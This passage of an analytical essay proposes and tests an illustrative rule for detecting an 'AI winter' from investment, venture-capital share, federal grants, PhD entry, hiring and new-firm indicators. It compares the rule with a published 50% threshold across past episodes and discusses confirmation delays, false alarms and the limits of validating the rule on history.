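| Investment (required) | Worldwide private AI investment, AI Index | Down 30% in real terms | April of the next year |
| Benchmark (required) | AI's share of worldwide venture capital, PitchBook | Below its level in the peak year for investment | January of the next year |
| Grants | US federal AI research, core and crosscut, NITRD "actual" figures | Down 30% in real terms | 14 to 20 months after the fiscal year |
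| Doctoral entry | New computer science PhD students, fixed group of departments, Taulbee Survey | Down 30% | Usually the next spring |
| Specialist hiring | US postings for specialised AI occupations, Lightcast | Down 30% | Early the next year |
| Newly funded firms | Newly funded AI companies worldwide, AI Index | Down 30% | April of the next year |

A period counts as an AI winter if both compulsory conditions and the same two of the other four hold for two consecutive years. Fiscal years count towards the calendar year in which they end, and doctoral entry counts towards the year in which students start.

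The rule uses private investment rather than corporate investment because much of the money in corporate investment goes to the former owners of acquired companies. The benchmark condition requires only that AI did worse than other start-ups, by any amount. If an AI crash also hurts biotechnology and other fields, requiring AI to do 30% worse could make the test miss the crash.

The quorum guards against large but harmless falls in investment. Suppose private AI investment reaches $600 billion in 2026. A 30% fall in 2027 would meet the threshold but still leave investment at $420 billion before inflation, more than investors put in during 2025. A stock market listing by OpenAI or Anthropic could also cut private investment sharply, but it would not reduce grants or doctoral entry.

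Three further terms deal with changes in the data:

- **Revisions.** Both figures in a comparison must come from the same edition. The first edition that covers the second year decides the result, and later revisions do not reopen it.
- **Discontinued series.** If a publisher stops a series, or changes its definition without recalculating earlier years, the series counts as missing from then on.
- **Missing data.** A missing series does not count as a fall. If it could have changed the result, the verdict is "undetermined".

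The last term avoids filling gaps with estimates. The OECD describes several ways to estimate missing values but warns that all of them rest on assumptions.

The rule has at least two weaknesses. Hiring and the number of newly funded firms both depend on investors, so they can meet the quorum without adding much independent evidence. The investment figures are worldwide, but the figures for grants and hiring cover only the United States, and those for doctoral entry cover only the United States and Canada, so the rule could miss a winter elsewhere.

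### Four episodes

The published rule in the comparison is a 50% fall in annual global investment, which *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (Grunewald, 2023) used for its 2023 forecast. "Not needed" marks figures that could not change the verdict because a compulsory condition had already failed.

| | 1974–1980 | 1987–1993 | 2021–2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real private investment | Missing | Missing | Met in 2023 only (down 36%) | Not met: record in 2025 |
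| AI's share of venture capital | Missing | Missing | Not met: rose from 18.7% to 24.7% | Not met: still rising in the US |
| Grants | Missing | Unclear: down 29% or 55% by 1993 | Not needed | Not met: up in the 2025 estimate |
| Doctoral entry | Missing | Missing | Not needed | Not met: down 15% in 2025 |
| Specialist hiring | Missing | Missing | Wider counts conflict | Not met on Indeed's wider count |
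| Newly funded firms | Missing | Missing | Not met: down 15% or 17% in 2022, depending on the edition | Not met: record in 2025 |
| **Illustrative rule** | **Undetermined** | **Undetermined** | **No winter** | **No winter** |
| **Published 50% rule** | **Undetermined** | **Undetermined** | **Depends on the data** | **No winter** |

The table has no figures for any indicator in the 1970s. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) charts AI dissertations from 1956 onwards, but these show how many people finished doctorates rather than how many enrolled. The society membership figures in *Communications of the ACM* don't measure hiring or grants either, because a society's members may have no job or grant in AI.

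Grants are the only indicator that can be estimated for the second winter. Federal funding for AI research in 1993, as estimated in the *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, was about 29% below its earlier peak after inflation if the peak excludes DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, and about 55% below if the peak includes it. Neither figure is reliable, because the sources counted AI research differently.

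The period 2021–2023 does not meet the illustrative rule, because AI's share of venture capital rose and real private investment was down by at least 30% in only one year. The investment result depends on how the rule treats revisions. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) put the real fall for 2022 at 32%, but Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) revised the figures, which reduced that fall to 28%. If the rule had scored each year from the first edition to cover it, both 2022 and 2023 would have met the investment condition.

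The hiring figures for 2022 conflict on whether AI hiring rose or fell. Indeed's count of postings that mention AI fell steeply after March. Lightcast's figures, in Stanford HAI's 2023 report, show an increase over 2021 in the four leading states it compared.

The 50% rule doesn't specify which investment series to use, so the same episode can pass or fail depending on the choice. Private investment fell too little to pass, but the OECD's series for AI venture capital passes, and so does corporate investment, which fell 50.4% after inflation.

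Revisions to the data can turn a fall into a rise. Grunewald mentioned an apparent 49% fall in corporate AI investment between 2014 and 2015, very close to his threshold. Stanford HAI's figures now show a 34% increase between those years.

Late 2026 is the easiest case to judge. AI companies raised $519 billion in venture capital in the first three quarters, so the full-year total cannot be 30% or 50% below that of 2025. Doctoral entry, which may already be close to 30% below its peak, is the only series in the table that might soon meet its condition.

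### Changing the threshold and the duration

The illustrative rule gives the same four results if the threshold is raised to 40% or 50%, or if the duration is changed to one or three years. The two early episodes stay undetermined because the data are missing. The other two stay at "no winter" at any investment threshold because AI's share of venture capital rose.

Without the benchmark and the quorum, the choice matters a great deal. The table uses the 2026 edition of the AI Index and gives the largest number of consecutive years in which investment was at least the stated amount below its 2021 peak. A test that requires two years gives a signal wherever the number is two or more.

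| Investment series | Down 30% | Down 40% | Down 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, current dollars | 0 years | 0 years | 0 years |
| Private, real | 1 year | 0 years | 0 years |
| Corporate, current dollars | 1 year | 1 year | 0 years |
| Corporate, real | 3 years | 1 year | 1 year |

Three thresholds, three durations and four series give 36 possible tests, eight of which signal a winter. Six of those eight require the threshold to be met for only one year. The other two use real corporate investment with a 30% threshold, which it met every year from 2022 to 2024. With a 40% threshold, the same series narrowly fails the two-year test because it was down 39% in 2024.

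For the second winter, the grant figures pass the test at every threshold and duration in this range if they include Strategic Computing, and fail at all of them if they don't.

### Confirming a winter that began in January 2027

The illustrative rule could confirm such a winter in April 2029 at the earliest, because it requires full figures for 2027 and 2028, and the AI Index normally publishes each year's investment total the following April.

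| Required duration | Last year needed | Earliest confirmation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2027 | April 2028 | 15 months |
| Two years | 2028 | April 2029 | 27 months |
| Three years | 2029 | April 2030 | 39 months |

These dates assume that investment drops at once and that hiring and newly funded firms make up the quorum. If investment instead stayed at its old level until July 2027 and then halved, the total for 2027 would be down by only 25%. The first qualifying year would then be 2028, and confirmation would come in April 2030 at the earliest.

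Grants and doctoral entry would probably take longer. Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026, and many students who will start in autumn 2027 are applying now. If the quorum depended on grants, and grants first fell far enough in fiscal 2028, the rule would also require figures for fiscal 2029, which NITRD might not publish until May 2031.

A two-year test might not identify a winter until it is over. It would have given little warning of the fall in private investment that began in 2022, because that fall had reversed by 2024. The NBER announces the start of a recession much sooner, but it has monthly data.

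### Speed against false alarms

Requiring a shorter fall in investment lets the test detect a winter earlier but causes more false alarms. Suppose that, outside real winters, a sharp fall in investment begins once every ten years on average. Half of these falls last at least two years, and a fifth last at least three. Over 20 years, a test that requires a one-year fall would give two false alarms on average, a two-year test one, and a three-year test 0.4. Each extra year required also delays detection of a real winter by a year.

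The best test depends on how much harm a wrong result would do. A university deciding whether to hire permanent staff for a new AI department might prefer the one-year test, since it would lose little by postponing the decision. A government deciding whether to rescue AI laboratories with public money has more reason to wait. Both could use the same data in two stages, treating a quarterly fall in investment as a warning and reaching a verdict only after two full years. The warning would have been triggered in mid-2026, when investment fell after the very large deals of the first quarter.

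### Why past episodes cannot validate the rule

Even with complete data, two or three winters would be far too few to show that a rule works. A rule that detects winters only half the time has a 25% chance of catching both of two winters by luck, and a 12.5% chance of catching all of three. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect record is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 22% for two winters and 37% for three.

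The false-alarm rate is also hard to estimate. The illustrative rule gives no false alarms between 2014 and 2025, but even if those 12 years were independent, the true rate could be as high as 22% a year. The uncertainty is even greater because one boom or slump affects several years.

A designer who already knows the history can also adjust a rule until it fits. Three episodes allow only eight patterns of "winter" and "no winter", so at least five of the 36 investment tests above must give identical answers on all three. There would be no way to tell from those episodes which of the five was best. Statistical methods for choosing weights do not help. The OECD advises against analysing how indicators move together when there are few cases relative to the number of indicators.

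Researchers disagree about which past periods were AI winters. If Communications of the ACM is right that the first winter never happened, a rule that detects one in the 1970s has failed. Funding sources have also changed, so even a rule that fits the 1980s perfectly, when the field depended on the Defense Department, might work badly now that it depends on private investors.

Busts in other technologies provide more cases. Grunewald lists falls of 24% in solar energy investment from 2011 to 2013 and 48% in private investment in cryptocurrency companies from 2018 to 2019. A 30% threshold would count only the cryptocurrency fall as a winter, and a 50% threshold would count neither. With dozens of such cases, researchers could estimate how often investment halves and how long it usually stays low. The cases would be less useful for the rest of the rule, since few other industries depend so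 heavily on both government grants and people with doctorates.
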